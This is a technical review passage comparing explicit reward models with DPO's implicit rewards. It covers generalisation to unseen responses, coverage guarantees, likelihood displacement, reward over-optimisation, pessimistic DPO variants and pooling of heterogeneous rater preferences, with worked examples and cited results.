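$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \big[ S(y^w) - S(y^l) \big], \qquad S(y) = \sum_{j,k} \rho_{jk}(y)\, \big\langle h(x', y'_{<j}),\; h(x, y_{<k}) \big\rangle$$

The sum covers every token $j$ of the unseen response and every token $k$ of the training response. Each term measures how similar the texts before those two tokens are, and a coefficient determines whether that similarity raises or lowers the score:

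$$\rho_{jk}(y) = \mathbb 1[y'_j = y_k] - \pi(y'_j \mid x, y_{<k}) - \pi(y_k \mid x', y'_{<j}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid x', y'_{<j})\, \pi(v \mid x, y_{<k})$$

If the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive, and similarity has the same effect as in the explicit model. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place. Paraphrases often differ in this way, so a training step that raises the probability of the preferred response can lower the probability of its paraphrase.

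Suppose a prompt has four one-word answers, and people preferred "yes" to "no". For simplicity, assume every representation has length 1, and the similarity is 0.9 between answers that agree in meaning and 0.2 between answers that don't. The table gives the changes in reward, in units of $\eta g$ for the explicit reward and $\eta g \beta^2$ for the implicit one.

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
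|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (preferred in training) | 50% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| "certainly" (unseen) | 20% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| "no" (rejected in training) | 20% | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| "nope" (unseen) | 10% | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The explicit model now ranks "certainly" above "nope", although neither was in the training pair. The implicit rewards of both fell by the same amount, regardless of their meaning. "Yes" started out more likely than "no", so boosting "yes" and cutting "no" by the same factor leaves less probability for everything else. If "no" had started out more likely, the implicit rewards of both unseen answers would have risen.

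### Words that never occur in training

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalises this example. It assumes fixed representations, single-token responses, and a training set that both kinds of model can rank perfectly. None of the test responses occur as responses in training. With a small enough learning rate, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50%, regardless of how long training runs or how good the representations are.

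The proof relies on the final layer having one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. With single-token responses, the winner and loser share the same normalising term, which cancels, so a training step changes only the rows of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in the training responses therefore keep their original rows and the relative probability they had under the reference policy. Their implicit rewards stay equal, and a tie counts as half correct.

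The explicit model does better only if its representations allow it. Its weights converge in direction to the max-margin separator, the smallest-norm weight vector that scores the winner of every training pair at least 1 point above the loser. The theorem guarantees that the model will eventually get right every test pair that this separator ranks correctly, which could be all of the test pairs or none.

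Real responses have many tokens, and most common tokens occur somewhere in a large dataset, so a complete failure like this is unlikely in practice. New prompts are less of a problem than new tokens. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar assumptions, implicit rewards can generalise to unseen prompts if the responses stay the same. When training also changes the representations, both update formulas gain extra terms that depend on the architecture, so only experiments can show how much of the effect remains.

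### A test with reworded answers

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, adjusting every weight, then tested them on reworded responses.

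| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | Test | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing. The implicit reward ranked the disagreeing response first almost every time, whereas Theorem 2 predicts ties.

The wording may explain the figure of 0.02. Both reworded agreements begin with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected training responses also begin with "My". Training made "My" a less likely first word, which probably lowered the implicit reward of the reworded agreements. The reworded disagreements begin with "I lean toward", and no training response starts with "I". This is still an effect of token overlap, as the theory predicts, but the figure depends on how a handful of sentences happened to begin. If the reworded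 agreements had started with "In my opinion", the implicit reward might have looked much better.

### Paraphrase, translation and new domains

In a larger test, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, in separate runs, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset for mathematical reasoning. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers also tested the rewards on the maths and code pairs of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives average accuracy over the six models and three runs of each.

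| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
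| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

On paraphrased chat responses, explicit reward models did better than implicit ones built from the same language model in every comparison. The gap was largest when models trained on RewardMATH ranked maths solutions from RewardBench. Only the source of the data was new, but the implicit model's accuracy fell to chance while the explicit model's stayed almost perfect.

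The translation results fit the explanation less well. French shares few words with English, so a reward that relies on tokens should do worse on French than on English paraphrases, but the implicit reward did better on French. Under paraphrase, it lost more of its advantage over guessing (50% accuracy) than the explicit model did, about 46% against 26%. It lost less in French (21% against 42%) and Spanish (23% against 36%), although its accuracy was lower throughout. The implicit reward may have relied on names, numbers, formatting or rough length, which survive translation. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

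Token overlap doesn't explain the results in new domains either. After training on chat, the implicit reward was 22 points ahead of the explicit one on RewardBench maths and 8 points ahead on code. After training on maths, it was 14 points ahead on code. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. Their theory predicts neither a particular advantage for the explicit model when the domain changes nor a large advantage for the implicit reward.

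Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap of more than 10 points on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs to token overlap, because new responses in a familiar domain often make familiar points in different words. Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap of this kind, possibly because they repeated the training data less. They made one pass for the explicit models and two for DPO, while Razin and colleagues made five passes over a small dataset, until both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly.

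### Memorisation and the output layer

Later experiments suggest that implicit rewards memorise more easily. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) replaced the preference labels in HH-RLHF with random ones and trained both kinds of model from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint. After three passes through the data, DPO's training loss was close to zero, so it had memorised the random labels, while the explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. On validation pairs with the original labels, the explicit model's loss also stayed at that level, but DPO's rose.

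Zhang and colleagues point to the size of the output layer. In this network, the explicit model's final layer has about 2,000 weights, and the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. But the explicit model can also adjust more than a billion weights below its final layer. It may memorise more slowly, and three passes are too few to rule that out.

One of the variants Razin and colleagues tested also provides evidence that the size of the output layer doesn't explain poor generalisation. It gives the language model a prompt and a response, asks whether the response is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It has the same large output layer as DPO, but its accuracy was 71.4% on UltraFeedback and averaged 66.6% on the paraphrases and translations, much closer to the ordinary explicit model than to DPO's reward. Its training loss was also different,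 so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of layer size.

Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the gap with Llama-3.1-8B and found evidence against both. The first was that the representations in the middle of a response, which normally affect only the implicit reward, could be misleading. But an explicit model that averaged the representations at every token generalised like the standard one. The second was the reference policy, but removing it from the implicit reward didn't close the gap. In both explicit models, the words of the response affect the score mainly through the representations, as the token-overlap explanation requires.

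Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on ordinary preferences. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, so they knew the correct preference probabilities. The explicit model predicted these probabilities more accurately than the implicit one, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled responses. They describe the training settings as the same, but their appendix lists a learning rate for the explicit model that is ten times DPO's, which may account for part of the difference.

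*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, includes one DPO model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. Its implicit reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while three explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. This result agrees with the controlled comparisons, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward type because the models were trained on different data.

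### From better rankings to better policies

A reward's accuracy on new responses matters most when the reward is used to label them for further training. Two experiments tested this by varying only the source of the labels in iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that samples and labels new responses in rounds.

| Experiment | Offline DPO | Implicit labels | Explicit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: Gemma-2B, win rate against GPT-4 | 10.1% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
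| Zhang and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, average win rate | 63.3% | 66.8% | 72.7% |

Explicit labels produced the better policy both times. A likely reason is that their ranking is more accurate, but implicit labels also tend to push the policy further in the direction it has already moved, even when that direction is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an explicit reward model helped without any new responses. When they trained DPO on the original pairs but replaced part of each label with the explicit model's predicted probability, the average win rate rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Probabilities from an implicit model worked less well. But the advantage of explicit labels depends on good data. When each preference had a 45% chance of being flipped, three rounds of iterative DPO with an explicit model ended with a win rate of 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO.

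Two rewards can also differ greatly in accuracy but lead to similar policies. In the example with four one-word answers, suppose DPO trains until the implicit reward of "yes" is 2 points above that of "no", with $\beta = 1$. The policy still can't rank "certainly" against "nope", but its chance of giving an agreeing answer rises from 70% to 90%. An explicit reward that scored both agreeing answers 2 points above the others would raise that chance to 95%. The implicit reward is 50% accurate on the unseen pair and the explicit reward is 100% accurate, yet the policies' chances of agreeing differ by only 5 percentage points. DPO can do well by favouring the one good answer it was trained on, while a reward model in stage two has to score whatever the policy writes.

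Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy either, as He and colleagues and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* show. Reinforcement learning also needs clear gaps between the scores of different responses.

Razin and colleagues measured these gaps relative to the overall spread of each model's scores. On UltraFeedback, the average gap was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones, and explicit models had larger average gaps in every test category. This should make them better suited to reinforcement learning, as long as they give the better response the higher score. On RewardBench maths, the explicit models trained on chat had an average gap of 1.09 but ranked only 51.3% of pairs correctly, so a policy trained on their scores would get a strong signal that was wrong almost half the time.

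## What happens on responses the data did not cover

The DPO loss contains only the responses that people compared, and it depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Both can therefore become less likely during training, and the loss doesn't determine which other responses become more likely instead.

### One response that nobody compared

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 49.5% each and response C 1%. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −2, and $\beta = 1$. People compare A with B as often as we like, but they never see C. A wins 73% of the time, so the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A is $e$ times as likely as B. That is true of every policy of the form

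$$\pi(A) = 0.73\,(1-c), \qquad \pi(B) = 0.27\,(1-c), \qquad \pi(C) = c$$

for any $c$ below 1.

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | DPO loss | KL from the reference | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73.0% | 26.9% | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 72.4% | 26.6% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 0.58 | 1.67 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.58 | 4.50 | −6.48 |

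The last policy almost always produces the worst response, and it fits the comparisons as well as the first.

A reward model trained on the same comparisons can also give C any score, but once that score is fixed, the policy training that follows has only one optimum. If C's score lies between those of A and B, the KL penalty keeps C's probability between 0.5% and 1.5%. C would reach 50% only if the reward model scored it about 5.2 points above B, more than five times the gap it learned between A and B.

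The two approaches differ more sharply if the reference policy never produces C. The KL penalty is then infinite for any policy that produces C, so the two-stage pipeline excludes C whatever finite score it has. The DPO loss on A and B still allows a policy to produce C. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that the policies the two-stage pipeline can return are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. A review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), gives a family of such minimisers in which C has probability $\alpha$, B has probability 0 and A has probability $1-\alpha$. The loss is the same for any $\alpha$ below 1, and the policy can produce C for any $\alpha$ above 0.

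Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which makes the loss even less restrictive. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse pairs that have no responses in common and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. The loss approaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero, provided that each preferred response keeps some probability, however small. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches that minimum, but not which policies minimise the loss. The loss therefore permits a policy that puts nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset. A typical training run may not produce such a policy, because a language model shares its parameters between responses and developers usually stop after a few passes through the data.

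### How much coverage each approach needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the two approaches by how well the reference policy, which generates the pairs in their analysis, covers other policies. Global coverage, as defined earlier, puts one limit on the probability ratio for every policy:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi, x, y$$

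Partial coverage is the weaker condition because it requires such a limit, $C_K$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $K$.

Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference's own responses, and suppose that an explicit reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. Up to constant factors, the losses in regularised value are at most

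$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\epsilon}, \qquad \text{two-stage: } C_K \sqrt{\epsilon} \;\text{ with } K = \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The two-stage pipeline needs only partial coverage because bounded scores limit how far its policy can move. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, stage two can make a response at most $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as likely as before. For DPO, if the policy class includes, for each possible response, a policy that always gives it, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses, about $10^{470}$ for 100 tokens. Neither bound is numerically useful for a language model, and Song and colleagues point out that $C_K$ can also be exponentially large, though it can't exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$.

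A counterexample shows that DPO can fail without global coverage even when its implicit reward is accurate on the responses the reference policy produces. There are three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third, so the optimal policy divides its probability between the first two. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both of these and $\beta = 0.1$, each gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its optimal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite, and the regularised value is minus infinity. More comparisons of the first two responses would not reveal the error, because it is the same for both and cancels in the difference between their rewards.

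A real language model gives every response some probability, so its loss would be finite but could be large. If the reference probability of the third response were $10^{-100}$, raising it to 9.5% would add about 22 to the KL divergence and 2.2 to the penalty. The implicit reward of that response would be nearly 23. Training against a reward model with scores between −1 and 1 could not raise the response's probability above $10^{-91}$.

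The result therefore depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that with an unbounded reward model, the two-stage pipeline could fail in the same way. They consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. This is harder with DPO because training never computes its implicit reward on unseen responses.

Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO in their theorem, but only if the implicit reward is accurate, so the theorem doesn't contradict Gopalan and colleagues' example of failure despite full coverage. Song and colleagues also assume that the reward is accurate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar local condition for training on fresh samples, and its guarantees include learning the preferences.

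### Why the KL penalty needs fresh samples

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a developer estimates it by sampling from the policy and averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If C has a probability of 50% in the first example, half of the samples are C, and each contributes $\log 50$, or about 3.9. C never appears in the preference dataset, so averaging the log-ratio over equal numbers of A and B gives −0.8 instead of the true divergence of 1.67.

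Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds this missing measurement to DPO. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of human comparisons, samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence, and adds $\lambda$ times that estimate to the loss. Nobody has to label the new responses, so HyPO needs no reward model. With a small $\lambda$ in the A, B and C example, HyPO would choose the policy with the lowest divergence among those that fit the comparisons, which gives C a probability of about 1.1%. It would do the same if C were the best response, because the penalty does not measure quality.

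They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the extra regularisation closed only part of the gap between DPO and PPO. HyPO is also slower than DPO because it samples responses during training. One pass over a chat dataset took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same hardware.

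### When the preferred response loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

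The simplest experiments used one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, while "No" and "Never" gained. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" was less harmful. Llama's "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" replaced it.

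The output layer has a vector for each token, and a training step moves the model's internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a two-coordinate example, "No" is preferred to "Never", and the token vectors are $(-1, 0.2)$ for "No", $(-1.5, 0)$ for "Never" and $(1, 0)$ for "Yes". The internal vector then moves in the direction $(0.5, 0.2)$, which changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −0.46, −0.75 and +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. This calculation ignores changes to the token vectors, which are also trained.

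For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^w$ and $H^l$ are the sums of the internal vectors before each token of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^w, H^l \rangle - \| H^w \|^2$$

Models were trained on groups of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. Two simpler measures, edit distance and the similarity of the final internal vectors, did not predict this drop.

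Safety training with DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and comparing two refusals gives no information about how bad it is to comply. Unfamiliar text was not the cause, because each model had written the answers it was trained on.

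Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. This filtering also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that imitates preferred answers did. The experiments used DPO and a close variant, so they don't show whether a two-stage pipeline trained on the same pairs would have avoided the problem.

Displacement can also be useful when it moves probability to better responses. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with comparisons among only the first 50 and the best response among the rest. Both DPO and an online two-stage method made the best response more likely while making the preferred responses in the data less likely. They could do this because the shared features let them generalize from the comparisons to unseen responses. In another simulation without shared features, DPO still shifted probability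 to unseen responses, although the data contained no information about their quality.

### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

In the two-stage pipeline, the reward model can be wrong about unseen responses. The second stage trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are high by mistake. This can lead to reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

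Suppose the reward model in the A, B and C example scores C at 1.5, half a point above A, although C's true reward is −2. With $\beta = 1$, the KL penalty keeps C's probability at 2.4%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 75%. A bounded score and a KL penalty therefore don't protect the policy from this kind of error if $\beta$ is small.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak in general. In their example, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time. When there are 1,000 comparisons, it gives each of two rare responses once in 2,000 attempts and a fourth response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one of the rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The reward class contains only two functions, and each scores a different rare response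 highly.

In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears, so both reward functions fit equally well and training may produce the wrong one. DPO's policy class in this example consists of the optimal policies for the same two rewards, so both approaches return the same policy. With the wrong reward and $\beta = 0.05$, that policy gives the bad rare response 96% of the time and earns an expected reward of 0.02. The safe response falls from 50% to 4%, even though it won most of its comparisons. The wrong reward causes this likelihood displacement, which also occurs in the two-stage pipeline.

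Increasing $\beta$ to about 0.14 would raise the expected reward to 0.47, close to the safe response's reward of 0.5. But Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that sometimes no value of $\beta$ gives DPO a comparable result.

### Pessimistic versions of DPO

Pessimism means giving less credit to responses whose rewards the data leave uncertain. One way to do this builds on a method from Fisch and colleagues, who train several explicit reward models and then fit the policy so that its implicit reward differences match those of the models on a fixed set of responses. The pessimistic version looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of the plausible rewards. The method still needs separate reward models, but it doesn't need sampling during training.

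Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) needs no reward model. It adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. If a policy makes a response 50 times as likely as the reference does, the ratio is 50 and the logarithm is only 3.9. In the DPO loss, the change is to replace $\log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with

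$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the new penalty can make a response roughly 11 times as likely as the reference does, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone. In the example with the safe response, χPO at $\beta = 0.05$ gives that response more than 99% of the time, even with the wrong reward.

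The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the shortfall in expected true reward is at most of order

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi') \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $V$ is an upper bound on the gap between any two implicit rewards. The guarantee depends on the data's coverage of $\pi'$ and of no other policy, a property called single-policy concentrability. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class.

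The theorem assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy under the new penalty. $\beta$ must also be tuned to the comparison policy, or the bound grows in proportion to $C(\pi')$ instead of its square root.

The limit $V$ has to apply to unseen responses too. In the A, B and C example, the χPO loss at $\beta = 1$ is the same whether C's probability is 1% or 50%, just as with DPO. At 50%, C's implicit reward is about 54. A limit of 3 on the gaps would keep C's probability near 2.5%, but the clipping in the loss applies only to pairs in the dataset, so clipping alone doesn't enforce the limit on C.

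In Huang and colleagues' tests on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO helped most when training was long or $\beta$ was small.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference was not significant at the usual setting (first row). χPO also got worse with four passes at $\beta = 0.05$, though less than DPO did.

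Some later methods apply pessimism to unreliable labels. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to noisy and private labels. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of labelled comparisons to estimate a range of plausible reward gaps, then trains the policy for the worst case in that range. This method needs no reward model, but the resulting bias can persist even as the number of unlabelled training examples grows.

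χPO's assumption about the source of the pairs often fails. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to other developers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid the assumption with a method called PEPO. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. They then rescale the policies to make them comparable, take the lowest value that any of them gives each response, and normalise the results.

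Suppose one policy gives C a probability of 50% and another gives it 1%, and both have learned the correct ratio between A and B. Rescaling makes them agree on A and B, and taking the minimum then gives C 1% in the combined policy. Taking the minimum would not help if both policies overrated C, which could happen with language models because all the policies start from the same network.

PEPO's guarantee also depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and it doesn't require a reward model or knowledge of the data's source. It applies to regularised value and assumes Bradley-Terry labels and bounded implicit reward gaps. But the proof covers only the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own parameters. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is far too large to be useful for text.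 Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the data's source is unknown.

The PEPO experiments used UltraFeedback for training and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch. PEPO reached 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. The PEPO runs used a faster version that combines the policies token by token, not the exact sampling procedure in the theory. Both versions run several policies to generate an answer, and neither produces a single model that a developer could train further.

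## What each approach assumes about the preferences

The standard two-stage pipeline and standard DPO share two assumptions about people's choices. The first is that each response to a prompt has a single reward. The second is the Bradley-Terry link, which applies the sigmoid to the difference between two responses' rewards to get the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO relies on both assumptions, even though it never trains a reward model.

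### Preferences that no reward explains

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. No set of rewards can represent this cycle. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.64. Stage two then returns the reference policy, because no change to the policy would increase the expected reward. DPO does too, because equal implicit rewards mean the probabilities are unchanged from the reference.

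In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that with an unrestricted policy class, the two methods have the same optimum whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The only other condition is that some finite rewards minimise the loss.

Staying at the reference policy can be a poor result. If the reference produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, a policy that always answers A would beat the reference in 62% of comparisons.

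The result also depends on which pairs people compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that even when no reward explains the preferences, the Bradley-Terry fit is still a projection weighted by comparison counts. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. A then gets the highest reward and B the lowest. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, both methods produce A 97% of the time. If nearly all comparisons were between B and C instead, both would produce B 97% of the time.

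Preferences can violate Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* notes. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each with log-odds of about 1, then A must beat C about 88% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but no rewards fit all three percentages.

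Conversely, a dataset can fit Bradley-Terry perfectly for reasons unrelated to human judgment. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that Bradley-Terry holds whenever the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two separate distributions. For example, a developer might always label a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. The reward that fits these labels is the log of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing a given response and the weak model's.

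### Raters who disagree

Three people with consistent opinions can together produce the cycle above. If one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority of two to one prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses to analyse pooled preferences.

Pooling raters' preferences causes problems even without a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides raters into types and takes the average reward across types as the goal. Each type has its own rewards and chooses between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model based on them. In one example, three equally common types rate summaries by length. The last two columns below use a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$.

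| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Best policy for the average | DPO or two-stage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49% | 32% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2% | 36% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49% | 32% |

Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. Type 1 strongly prefers long summaries to medium ones, but the comparisons don't record the strength of a preference, and the other two types mildly prefer medium. Bradley-Terry fits the pooled choices exactly, with a reward gap of 0.013 in favour of medium, so a perfect fit doesn't mean the model has learned the average reward.

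A population in which everyone preferred medium summaries by 0.013 would produce the same labels, so no method could distinguish the two populations using anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that learning the average reward from such data is impossible in general. Calculating the average also assumes that consistent choices reflect strong preferences. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a separate reliability, and under these models type 1 might choose more consistently just because they are more careful than the others.

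With unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. Changing the alternatives can therefore change the ranking. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one type of rater gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. Suppose the first two responses are equally common in the dataset. DPO gives the highest implicit reward to the second response when the third makes up 2% of the dataset, but to the first response when the third makes up 4%.

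*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which a linear reward model fitted to pooled votes ranks candidate A above candidate B even though every voter prefers B. The Borda count can't do this, because if everyone prefers B to A, B also does better than A against every alternative. The failure therefore occurs only when the reward class is too small to represent the Borda ranking.

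*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much pooling people's preferences can reduce average utility, using the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to that of the trained policy. Without a KL constraint, this ratio can be about twice as large for RLHF and DPO as for the best possible method. With a constraint, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can be exponentially large or unbounded, depending on how the pairs were sampled. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average, achieves the best possible ratio in both settings.

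The two approaches differ more once a developer knows who gave each label. Suppose one rater of each type labels every pair of summaries. The reward for a long summary minus the reward for a medium one is 3, −1 and −1 for the three raters, so the odds of all three choosing long rather than all three choosing medium are $e^{3-1-1} = e$. When the raters are unanimous, they choose long 73% of the time, and the log-odds are three times the average reward gap.

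Shirali and colleagues give a direct loss that finds the right policy using only unanimous pairs, and they prove that no direct loss can use the other pairs and still be certain to find it. In this example, the three raters agree only 9% of the time, so most pairs would go unused. A separate reward model for each type can learn from every label, and the developer can average the models' scores before training the policy. Averaging the implicit rewards of separate DPO policies would also work in principle, but training would no longer be a single supervised step.

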